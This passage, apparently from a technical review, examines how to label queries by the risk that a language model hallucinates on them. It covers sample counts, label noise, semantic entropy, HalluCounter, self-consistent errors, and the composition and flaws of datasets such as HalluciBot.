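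Temperature also affects how many samples a label needs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in benchmark comparisons into noise from the choice of questions and noise from random answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but random answers contributed more of it at 0.8 and differences between questions contributed more at 0.2. This would be expected if low temperatures push many questions toward being always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. In that case, fewer samples are enough at low temperatures, but the resulting labels may be of little use for a system that runs at a higher temperature.

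### More queries or more samples?

A team that can afford 60,000 answers could label 6,000 queries with ten samples each, or 60,000 queries with one. Miftakhova and Zaytsev give a bound that bears on this choice. For m queries with N samples each, it limits how much worse the trained predictor can be than the best one available:

excess loss ≤ 2G(m) + 2 log((1 − ε)/ε) · √(log(2|F|/δ)/(2mN))

G(m) measures how much the average loss on the m training queries can differ from the average on all queries, even with exact labels. |F| is the number of candidate predictors, and every prediction lies between ε and 1 − ε. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

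The second term comes from label noise and depends only on mN, the total number of answers, so it is the same for both of the team's options. The first term generally shrinks as the number of queries grows. On this bound, a team training a predictor should therefore add new queries before it draws more samples per query.

There are practical reasons to use more than one sample per query. Every new query needs a reference answer, and suitable queries may run out. Estimating the risk of a particular query, or checking a predictor's accuracy on it, also takes more than one sampled answer. The bound is only an upper limit, so we can't tell from it how large the difference between the two options will be.

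Miftakhova and Zaytsev also tested different values of N on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. Going from three samples to five to ten raised the probe's AUROC from 0.575 to 0.582 to 0.591 for Llama-2-7B, and from 0.525 to 0.538 to 0.583 for Qwen2.5-7B. The total number of answers also grew with N, so this doesn't test the budget choice. The paper's main results give 0.655 for Llama-2-7B with ten samples. The gap between 0.655 and 0.591 is larger than the gain from three samples to ten, so other details of the experiment may matter more than N.

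### Label noise limits the measured accuracy of predictors

Noisy labels make predictors look worse than they are. The observed rates vary across a dataset partly because the true rates differ and partly because of chance:

observed variance = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/N

Var(p) is the variance of the true rates, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(1 − p) over all queries. Now imagine a perfect predictor that knows every true rate. Its correlation with the observed rates is still only

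√(Var(p) / observed variance)

HalluciBot's counts have an observed variance of 0.164, of which chance accounts for about 0.013. The expected performance of any predictor based on the query alone therefore has a ceiling of about 0.96, so noise from having only six samples is a minor problem for that dataset as a whole.

The ceiling is high because most of HalluciBot's queries have rates near 0 or 1. Wang finds a similar pattern in benchmark results. The success rates of individual questions fit a Beta distribution, which describes values between 0 and 1. Its parameters are a and 1 − a, where a is the model's average accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped, with most questions near the two ends, and its ceiling is √(N/(N + 1)) whatever the average accuracy. The table compares these two cases with an invented dataset in which the rates cluster around 10%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage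 points.

| Samples (N) | HalluciBot's distribution | Wang's distribution | Rates clustered around 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Five or six samples per query are plenty when queries differ greatly in risk, but when their hallucination rates are close together, so few samples reduce a perfect predictor's measured correlation by more than half.

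Label noise complicates comparisons between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues report how well probes rank queries by success rate, using 50 samples per query for small models and five for GPT-OSS-20B. The formula above applies to ordinary correlation and only approximately to their rank correlation, but noise lowers both. Part of any gap between the small models and GPT-OSS-20B could therefore come from the labels.

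Researchers can estimate the ceiling from their own data, but they need to correct for small N. The raw variance of the observed rates includes chance variation, so it overstates Var(p). Adding queries does not reduce this bias. Wang tested this on differences between two models, using five answers per question and treating the results from 1,000 answers per question as the truth. Without the correction, the estimated between-question variance was still off by about 70% with 2,000 questions.

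### Bayesian and adaptive sampling

A model that makes no errors in six answers to a query may still fail on it later, so an observed error rate of zero is a poor summary of what is known. Bayesian methods report a range of plausible rates instead. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k errors in N answers, this gives a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k + 1, whose mean is (k + 1)/(N + 2). For zero errors in six answers, the mean estimate is 12.5%, with a 95% chance that the rate is below 35%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the same idea to answers with more than two possible grades.

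We can also use these distributions to compare queries. If a model gets one of six answers wrong on one query and three of six wrong on another, there is an 87% chance that the second query really is riskier. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* uses this calculation to decide whether one model truly improves on another for a given question.

Treating all rates as equally likely is a crude starting point because many queries have rates near 0 or 1. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) instead estimates the spread of rates from the data. It predicts the number of correct answers out of ten using an expected success rate for each question and a shared measure of how much true rates vary around that expectation. Two questions with the same predicted risk can therefore have different true rates.

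Bayesian estimates can also guide which prompt to sample next. Kher and colleagues set a threshold, such as a 90% success rate, and try to count how many prompts exceed it. After each answer, their program updates that prompt's distribution and then samples whichever prompt should most reduce the uncertainty in the count. It rarely returns to prompts that are clearly above or below the threshold. Compared with sampling all prompts equally, the best version needed 43–44% fewer answers on GAIA and the household tasks, and over 50% fewer on a benchmark that compares two models' replies. It gave no clear advantage on a set of harmful requests at a threshold of 95%, because the model's refusal rates for nearly all of them were too close to the threshold to classify quickly. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54–84% fewer answers.

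This approach suits triage labels, which depend only on whether a rate crosses a threshold. It suits soft labels less well, because queries far from the threshold get few samples and therefore rough estimates. Adaptive sampling can also bias the observed rate. If a team stops at the first wrong answer or after six correct ones, a query with a true rate of 10% will have an average observed rate of 21%, because an early error ends the sampling before correct answers can balance it. The Bayesian calculation remains valid under such a rule, so a team that samples adaptively should keep the full distribution, or at least the counts behind it, rather than only the fraction of wrong answers.

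## Can samples label a query without a reference answer?

The correctness labels described so far all need a reference answer, which most real users' questions lack. Disagreement among samples could substitute for one. A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer each time, while a model that is guessing should give different ones. HalluciBot's consensus label is based on this idea, but Watson and colleagues use that label only alongside a correctness label.

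The best-known early method of this kind is SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023. It samples several more responses to the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original response by whether the samples support it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes versions that compare the texts by shared word sequences or by embeddings. Later methods apply the same idea to the query as a whole rather than to the sentences of one response.

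### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures disagreement in meaning, so different wordings of the same answer do not count as disagreement. The version Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024 has three steps.

1. **Sample.** The model answers the query ten times at temperature 1.
2. **Group.** A program takes the answers in turn and compares each with one member of every existing group. An answer joins a group if the two entail each other, meaning that each must be true if the other is. Otherwise it starts a new group. The comparison includes the question, since "Paris" is not a statement on its own. GPT-3.5 made these judgements in the main experiments.
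3. **Compute the entropy.** With p(c) as the share of group c, semantic entropy is −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

The standard version computes p(c) from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in the group. A discrete version uses the fraction of answers in each group, so it needs only the model's text output. The two versions performed about equally well.

Here is the discrete version for ten invented answers to "What is the capital of Australia?"

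| Group | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2), "It's Sydney" (1) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Semantic entropy** | | | **0.90** |

Without grouping, the six different strings would have an entropy of 1.70. Grouped entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to ln 10 (2.30), when no two do. Bouchard and Chauhan rescale the grouped entropy to a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is 0.61 here.

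Like the consensus label, semantic entropy does not depend on which answer is correct. If six answers had been Sydney and three Canberra, the entropy would still be 0.90, but the observed error rate would have risen from 0.4 to 0.7. Semantic entropy can predict errors only to the extent that a model's sampled answers disagree more when the model is wrong.

Samples can often label a query without a reference answer. Farquhar and colleagues drew a separate answer to each query at temperature 0.1, graded it against the reference answer, and tested how well semantic entropy predicted the errors. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

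Later results are lower. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of about 0.70 for two Llama models on seven benchmarks, which include coding and agent tasks. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 on its own benchmark, against 0.825 for a detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other features. These studies use different models and questions, so the decline can't be attributed to any one cause, but it isn't safe to assume 0.790 for a new set of queries.

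Semantic entropy is also slow to compute. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. Two of them, Kossen and Gal, later worked with others to train probes that predict semantic entropy from a model's activations.

### HalluCounter

*HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for judging whether a model tends to hallucinate on a query. The method also starts from several responses, but it uses a trained classifier instead of the entropy formula.

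HalluCounter uses an entailment model to compare each response with the query and with all the other responses. Each comparison gives scores for entailment, contradiction and neutrality, so each response has six scores. A classifier uses these scores to predict whether the response is hallucinated. Some versions of the classifier also take the text of the query and the response as input. HalluCounter labels the query "hallucinated" if the classifier gives that label to at least half of its responses.

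The training data consists of about 75,000 queries: 24,665 from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and 50,695 science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions from the data-sharing site Kaggle. Six open models, from TinyLlama-1.1B to Llama-3-70B, answered each query ten times at temperature 1. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, compared the responses with the reference answers. HalluCounter therefore needs many reference answers for training, although it can label a new query without one.

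For a further 1,956 queries in the dataset, three annotators compared all ten responses with the reference answer, 19,560 responses in total. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83. These labels are useful beyond HalluCounter because anyone can use them to calculate an observed error rate for each query from human judgements alone.

The published comparison with other methods looks like this:

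| Method | *Jeopardy!* F1 | *Jeopardy!* AUROC | Kaggle F1 | Kaggle AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCounter | 0.743 | 0.820 | 0.782 | 0.760 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.651 | 0.811 | 0.674 | 0.755 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.427 | 0.813 | 0.671 | 0.899 |

InterrogateLLM asks a model to reconstruct the question from the answer. Urlana and colleagues conclude that HalluCounter beats both SelfCheckGPT and InterrogateLLM by a wide margin. This is true of F1, but F1 depends on each method's cutoff between safe and hallucinated, and InterrogateLLM used a fixed one. In AUROC, which needs no cutoff, HalluCounter is barely ahead of SelfCheckGPT and well behind InterrogateLLM on the Kaggle questions. HalluCounter's F1 advantage may come mostly from learning a good cutoff from labeled data.

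HalluCounter's headline claim of "over 90% average confidence" describes its classifier's consistency, not its accuracy. The confidence score is the share of a query's responses for which the classifier made the majority prediction, so it is always at least 50%. For Llama-3-70B's answers to *Jeopardy!* questions, the average confidence was 100%, yet a manual check found that HalluCounter had misclassified 23.4% of the sampled queries.

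### What disagreement catches and misses

A simpler method works when answers are short and easy to extract. In *When Models Hesitate*, an ACL student workshop paper, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts at temperature 0.7, using two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, for a total of 520 prompt-model pairs. A program extracted the final number or option letter from each response, and they used the entropy of the extracted answers as the warning signal. The method needs no entailment model and no access to the model's probabilities.

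The AUROC for predicting an incorrect majority answer ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Arana and colleagues describe this as competitive with semantic entropy, but their version groups these answers by exact match after normalising them. As they acknowledge, this makes the two methods functionally equivalent on such tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether grouping by meaning helps.

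Their counts do show how disagreement relates to error:

| | Most common answer right | Most common answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **All five samples agree** | 381 (correctly left alone) | 40 (missed errors) |
| **Samples disagree** | 38 (false alarms) | 61 (caught errors) |

The majority answer was wrong in 9.5% of unanimous cases and 61.6% of split cases, so disagreement is a strong warning sign. But using disagreement to label the majority answer as wrong misses 40 of the 101 errors, and 38 of the 99 answers flagged are correct. Cohen's kappa between disagreement and error is about 0.52.

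Disagreement does better as a stand-in for the any-error label. If a question has only one right answer, two different answers can't both be right, so all 99 split cases contain at least one wrong sample. Adding the 40 unanimous errors gives 139 cases with an any-error label of "yes". Disagreement identifies 71% of them with no false alarms.

Disagreement works worst as a substitute for the hallucination rate, because a query whose samples all agree may have an observed error rate of either 0 or 1. A team with unlabeled queries could reasonably use disagreement to decide which ones need attention, but it shouldn't record the unanimous ones as safe, because about one in ten of those in this study were answered wrong every time.

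The 520 cases come from only 130 prompts, each given to four models, so these percentages are rough. One task also makes the method look better than it is. For 30 of the prompts, such as a request for three colours in a specified format, the program recorded whether each response followed the instruction, without extracting an answer. The AUROC was 0.963 on these prompts, compared with 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on mathematics. But a program that can check compliance can find the failures directly, without looking for disagreement between responses.

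### The same wrong answer every time

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a new random draw may change them. They did not intend it to catch repeated errors. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." How much this limitation matters depends on how common such mistakes are.

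Published figures differ widely on how often wrong answers are the same in every sample. In the study by Arana and colleagues, 40 of 101 incorrect majority answers (40%) were unanimous. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of Llama-3-8B's hallucinations on SQuAD were identical in all ten samples.

Some of this gap may come from the number of samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, all five of five samples will repeat it 33% of the time, all ten of ten 11% of the time, and all fifteen of fifteen 4% of the time. Multiple-choice questions also have few possible wrong answers. The frequency of repeated errors therefore means little without the number of samples, the temperature and the type of question.

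Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter test. They counted an error as self-consistent only if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of all errors in larger models.

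Tan and colleagues then measured how well different methods separate each type of error from correct answers. For semantic entropy, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low AUROC on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from their definition, since they were chosen for their lack of variation. Correct answers often vary a little, so they can look less certain than these errors.

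The results are more informative for methods that do not rely on disagreement, such as asking the model whether its own answer is true. That method also did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75 on the self-consistent errors. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached 0.75 to 0.86, again below their results on inconsistent errors. Repeated errors seem hard to detect from the model's internal states as well as from its samples.

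Reasoning may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. Because the weights are the same in both modes, differences in training can't explain the results. For each problem with at least two wrong answers among eight samples, he calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers matched.

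Reasoning raised that chance in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. This could be because problems that remain difficult with reasoning produce more uniform errors, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The chance still rose in all nine combinations with enough data.

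Reasoning also lowered the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model is thus wrong on fewer queries, but its samples are less useful for detecting the errors it does make.

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it can otherwise answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy run and five samples. They then placed harmless text, such as a child's request for help with a school project, before each question and looked for wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of these hallucinations were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model and the certainty measure.

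That range means that a small change in the prompt can turn consistent correct answers into confident wrong ones. It isn't a frequency of repeated answers, because two of the three measures use token probabilities instead of samples. Simhi and colleagues also deliberately excluded facts the model never knew, so the range doesn't cover them.

The subject of the questions matters too. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that persist across prompts from errors that appear only with some prompts. Most errors on TruthfulQA persist, probably because its questions target popular misconceptions, while errors on the medical benchmark Med-HALT are much more random. On TruthfulQA, SelfCheckGPT's scores were significantly associated with whether answers were consistent (p < 0.001) but not with whether they were correct (p = 0.065). A disagreement label may therefore work well for medical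 questions where a model is guessing but poorly for questions about common myths.

### Different answers that are all acceptable

Samples can also disagree when all of them are correct. A model asked to "Name a country in Africa" might give ten different correct answers. The semantic entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, although the hallucination rate is zero. The argument that two different answers cannot both be right fails for any query with several correct answers. Bouchard and Chauhan note that exact matching is poorly suited to tasks such as summarisation for the same reason.

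Even a factual question with one answer can produce harmless variation. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, and either answer would probably have satisfied the person asking. The date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation.

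Grouping can also err by merging answers that differ. For a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, Farquhar and colleagues found that their system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, which hid a real disagreement. Whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question, so the researchers recommend checking some groupings by hand before relying on the method.

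Longer answers need to be broken up before they are compared, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. This detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether they were true. But it gives a score for each claim, not for the query that prompted the biography.

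### Second models and other remedies

Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Tan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing samples from two models should therefore expose many errors that sampling one model misses. Several teams have tried this, but Tan and colleagues note that it requires 10 to 20 extra answers per query. The second model can also be wrong where the first is right, which creates new false alarms.

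Their own alternative avoids the extra sampling. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on the second model's activations estimates whether the answer is wrong. A weighted average combines this estimate with that of a probe on the first model. When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 in all eight combinations.

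The second model can be small. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the first model's probe zero weight. However, both probes need answers already labeled right or wrong, so this method, like HalluCounter, reduces the need for reference answers but doesn't remove it.

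Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than adding a model. For multiple-choice queries, the options can appear in a different order each time. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the original agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. Rewording may likewise expose errors that depend on the prompt, but it won't expose every error. Simhi and colleagues found that some confident errors recurred under both of the introductory texts they tried. For the model Mistral on the quiz dataset TriviaQA, 28% of the confident errors found under either text occurred under both, compared with 5% expected by chance.

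*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* instead proposes training the model to give more varied responses when it is uncertain, so that its sampled answers are more likely to differ when it is guessing. This could help a company that plans to deploy the retrained model. It is less suitable for labeling queries for an existing model, because the training changes the distribution of answers that the label is supposed to describe.

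## How large are the labelled datasets, and what is in them?

Most labels depend on reference answers, so researchers build their datasets from published benchmarks, which include them. For HalluciBot, Watson and colleagues took 369,837 queries from 13 English question-answering datasets and collected 2,219,022 answers from GPT-3.5, six per query.

Watson and colleagues used about 718 million tokens, 116 million to reword the queries and 602 million to answer them, or roughly 1,900 tokens per labeled query. They give no price. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) quotes GPT-4o rates of $4 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, at which these tokens would cost between $2,900 and $11,500. A company can afford that once, but it would have to pay again for every new model.

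Watson and colleagues produced a second set of labels in a comparison run, which gave GPT-3.5 the original wording of 367,240 queries six times each. These labels estimate the hallucination rate of each exact query, unlike the labels used to train HalluciBot. The paper has no download link for either set.

### The source benchmarks

Three of the 13 datasets appear in two forms, which makes 16 sets of queries. The percentages below combine the published figures for each set's training, validation and test portions.

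| Set | Queries | All six right | All six wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extractive** | | | | |
| SQuAD | 85,892 | 69% | 3% | "Where is the Mona Lisa housed?" |
| **Multiple-choice** | | | | |
| PIQA | 17,461 | 57% | 6% | "How do you cut up a watermelon?" |
| MMLU | 15,289 | 38% | 16% | "When did the first pharaohs emerge in Egypt?" |
| SciQ | 13,667 | 77% | 2% | "Which is the final step of cell division?" |
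| BoolQ | 12,657 | 33% | 7% | "Are there 51 states in the United States?" |
| MathQA | 8,151 | 9% | 15% | "If n = 2^0.15 and n^b = 8, b must equal?" |
| OpenBookQA | 5,905 | 38% | 9% | "What raw material is consumed by chloroplast?" |
| ARC-Easy | 5,192 | 70% | 2% | "Where is water most likely to be brackish?" |
| ARC-Challenge | 2,589 | 52% | 6% | "How many valence electrons does selenium have?" |
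| TruthfulQA | 786 | 40% | 24% | "Which is denser, water vapor or air?" |
| **Closed-book** | | | | |
| TriviaQA | 87,812 | 49% | 20% | "Which English king ruled for the shortest period?" |
| HotpotQA | 71,887 | 21% | 41% | "EMU and Ugg boots both originated from where?" |
| SQuAD | 26,706 | 14% | 55% | As above, without the passage |
| SciQ | 13,582 | 35% | 19% | As above, without the options |
| WikiQA | 1,454 | 55% | 19% | "What is korean money called?" |
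| TruthfulQA | 807 | 28% | 21% | As above, without the options |

SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA supply 74% of the queries, so averages over the whole corpus mostly reflect short factual questions. TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, makes up only 0.4%.

MathQA is unusual because its results are spread almost evenly. Each possible number of wrong answers, from zero to six, accounts for 9% to 16% of its queries. Six answers are therefore less informative about a typical MathQA query than about a typical SciQ query, which GPT-3.5 nearly always answers correctly when given the options.

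The total of 369,837 overstates the number of different questions, because up to 41,000 of the closed-book queries repeat a question that also appears with a passage or answer options. Watson and colleagues kept each dataset's original training, validation and test splits for both forms, to prevent leakage between them.

GPT-3.5 returned no response for 2,293 samples, including 638 from MMLU and 543 from PIQA, because violent or explicit content caused errors. Some subjects are therefore probably underrepresented.

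### How the labels are distributed

| Wrong answers out of six | Queries | All | Extractive | Multiple-choice | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165,471 | 44.7% | 69.0% | 47.4% | 33.4% |
| 1 | 42,845 | 11.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 25,551 | 6.9% | 6.1% | 9.0% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 20,274 | 5.5% | 4.0% | 7.5% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 19,182 | 5.2% | 2.9% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 22,536 | 6.1% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
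| 6 | 73,978 | 20.0% | 2.6% | 8.4% | 32.1% |

Under the any-error label, 55% of queries are positive. For 21% of these, only one of the six answers was wrong. That share is 42% for extractive queries and about 15% for closed-book queries.

These are the least reliable positive labels. If the true error rate is one in six, another six answers would contain no errors about a third of the time, which would change the label to "no".

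About 88% of the queries that GPT-3.5 got wrong every time are closed-book. A predictor can therefore get a good deal of information about risk just from whether the query comes with a passage or answer options.

### The test set is a different kind of dataset

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 80,049 (26%) | 5,843 (13%) | 0 |
| Multiple-choice | 45,997 (15%) | 14,127 (32%) | 21,573 (94%) |
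| Closed-book | 176,446 (58%) | 24,521 (55%) | 1,281 (6%) |
| **Total queries** | **302,492** | **44,491** | **22,854** |
| At least one wrong answer | 54% | 61% | 60% |
| All six wrong | 20% | 23% | 13% |

Closed-book queries make up 58% of HalluciBot's training data but under 6% of its test data, because Watson and colleagues kept the benchmarks' own splits and could not label test questions without public answers, such as those in HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

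The imbalance is even greater for individual datasets. MMLU supplies 59% of the test set but only 281 of the 302,492 training queries. The closed-book part of the test set contains only SciQ and WikiQA questions, while 93% of the closed-book training queries come from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

A test score on this data therefore mainly measures how well a predictor transfers to multiple-choice exams. This is demanding in one respect, since MMLU is nearly absent from training. But the score gives no information about extractive queries and very little about closed-book ones, where GPT-3.5 fails most often. The validation set is a better guide to both types of query, although Watson and colleagues also used it to choose HalluciBot's decision threshold.

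GPT-3.5 also tended to fail less consistently on queries labelled positive in the test set, failing all six times on 22% of them, compared with 37% of positive training queries.

The published figures contain two unexplained discrepancies. Watson and colleagues state that MathQA's test set has no answers, yet they report labels for 2,985 of its questions, which make up 13% of HalluciBot's test set. This discrepancy needs an explanation. They also list 130 more queries with a "no" label than queries with zero wrong answers. The two numbers should be equal by definition, but the difference is too small to matter.

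### Benchmark questions as "real-world queries"

Most of this collection consists of questions written for exams, quizzes or research datasets, although Watson and colleagues describe it as "real-world queries" in their 2026 study of query wording. One MMLU item is an unfinished sentence, "A writ of certiorari from the Supreme Court indicates that the Court", which makes sense only with its answer options. Few people would think to ask a chatbot the HotpotQA question "What state was the man that Atchison County was named after from?"

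BoolQ and WikiQA are partial exceptions because their questions began as search-engine queries, but together they make up only 4% of the collection. The collection has no requests to write code, edit a letter or continue an earlier conversation, partly because such requests have no single reference answer. The labels may still help rank factual questions by risk, but the 36% error rate on this collection is weak evidence of how often GPT-3.5 failed its users.

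**Missing passages.** Each SQuAD question is about a particular passage, and some make little sense without it. For example, a reader given only "How did Frederick protect Silesia when he went to invade Saxony?" has to work out which Frederick and which invasion are meant. Another question in the collection, from an unnamed source dataset, is "Where did this pattern come from?", which no model could answer without knowing which pattern is meant.

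SQuAD questions without their passages make up 7% of the corpus but about a fifth of the queries that GPT-3.5 got wrong every time. Their labels correctly record that the model could not give the reference answer, but it may have failed because the researchers removed the passage. A predictor trained on these labels may therefore partly learn to recognise questions with missing context, rather than facts the model does not know. That could still be useful, since real users also leave out context.

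GPT-4o classified 25,280 of the queries in the 2026 study, about 7%, as unanswerable. These classifications are only a rough guide. For example, "Beyoncé would take a break from music in which year?" was classified as unanswerable, although it has a factual answer.

**Memorisation.** Accuracy drops on reworded queries, perhaps partly because of memorisation, and the size of the drop varies widely between datasets. On OpenBookQA's training questions, accuracy fell from 78.0% on the original wording to about 66% on the rewordings. On PIQA's, it fell only from 81.2% to about 78%. Another possible reason for the larger drop is that GPT-3.5 changed the meaning of some OpenBookQA questions while correcting their wording. The originals are often poorly formed, with an average well-formedness score of 0.56.

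**Language.** Both J.P. Morgan studies use only English queries. Paganelli and colleagues use mathematics problems in ten languages, so wider coverage is possible, at least where a program can check the answer.

### Other collections

Other teams have made different trade-offs between the number of queries, the number of answers and the quality of the check.

| Collection | Queries | Answers per query | Models | Check | Availability |
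|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, HalluciBot | 369,837 | 6, five of them to rewordings | GPT-3.5 | Mainly string matching | No download link |
| Watson and colleagues, 2026 | 368,620 | 6, all to rewordings | GPT-4o | LLM judge plus text measures | No download link |
| Anthropic, 2022 | TriviaQA plus arithmetic, coding and word-prediction tasks | 30 | Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters | String matching on TriviaQA | Models not public |
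| Ji and colleagues | Over 700 datasets, 15 types of task | 1 | Mainly Llama-2-7B | Three automatic measures | Code public |
| Urlana and colleagues, HalluCounter | About 75,000, plus 1,956 with human labels | 10 per model | Six open models | LLM judge; people for the smaller set | Public |
| Rykov and colleagues, PsiloQA | 70,044 | 1 | 24 models | GPT-4o marks wrong words | Public, CC BY 4.0 |

The Anthropic team sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1, five times as many as HalluciBot. If a model got 20 of them right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". On average, this has the same effect as training a predictor on a soft label that gives a one-third probability of a wrong answer.

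*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of tasks, including translation, summarisation and dialogue as well as question answering. Each query has one generated response, so the label doesn't measure how often the model would fail over repeated attempts. The labelling rule combines an entailment model with two scores that compare the response with a reference. A response counts as good if the reference material entails it and both scores are above their medians, and as bad if there is no entailment and both scores are below their medians.

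This rule leaves a response unlabelled when the measures conflict, which probably removes many borderline responses and makes the rest easier for a predictor to separate. Because the rule uses medians, a response's label also depends partly on how well the model did on other queries.

PsiloQA has 63,792 training items in 14 languages, nearly 23,000 of them in English. GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia passages, other models answered them without the passages, and GPT-4o then marked which words in each answer were wrong. The marking cost an estimated $535. Rykov and colleagues also removed questions that depend on the missing passage, such as those with a pronoun that refers to nothing. HalluciBot's closed-book SQuAD set would have benefited from the same step. PsiloQA has only one labelled answer per item, so it is better suited to training detectors that examine finished answers than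 to estimating a query's hallucination rate.

For checking a sampled label, HalluCounter's 1,956 human-labeled queries are probably the most useful part of any of these collections.

### The GPT-4o labels and the ageing of old ones

The 2026 study should show how labels change when a newer model answers the same queries. It labels 8.0% of extractive, 23.1% of multiple-choice and 44.5% of closed-book queries as risky.

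The counts behind these percentages add up to 368,620 queries, 1,217 fewer than the 369,837 that Watson and colleagues say they analysed. Missing queries can't fully explain the difference, because the study lists 947 more multiple-choice queries in its results (82,644) than in its description of the data (81,697). Some queries may be in the wrong category.

Even with consistent totals, comparing these labels with HalluciBot's would not measure progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, because the procedure also changed:

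- An LLM judge can accept a correct answer that string matching would reject, which lowers the measured error rate.
- A similarity filter removes some rewordings that change the question, which should lower it too.
- The new pipeline leaves out the original wording, which was easier for GPT-3.5 than the rewordings. On HalluciBot's figures, replacing it with a sixth rewording would raise the average error rate by about one percentage point.

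Old labels may have been reused, which is another reason not to compare the two sets. A fair comparison would give both models the same wordings and grade all the answers with the same check.

Labels can differ even between closely related models. The Anthropic team compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data. On 1,476 TriviaQA test questions, only one of the two models was right, and each model answered a substantial share of these questions correctly.

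Better models can also remove most of the positive labels from a dataset. MMLU and MathQA supply about 81% of the positive labels in HalluciBot's test set. If a newer model answered all those questions correctly every time and did no better on the rest, the share of positive queries would fall from 60% to about 11%. A predictor trained on GPT-3.5's errors would then raise many false alarms, even if it still ranked the queries sensibly.

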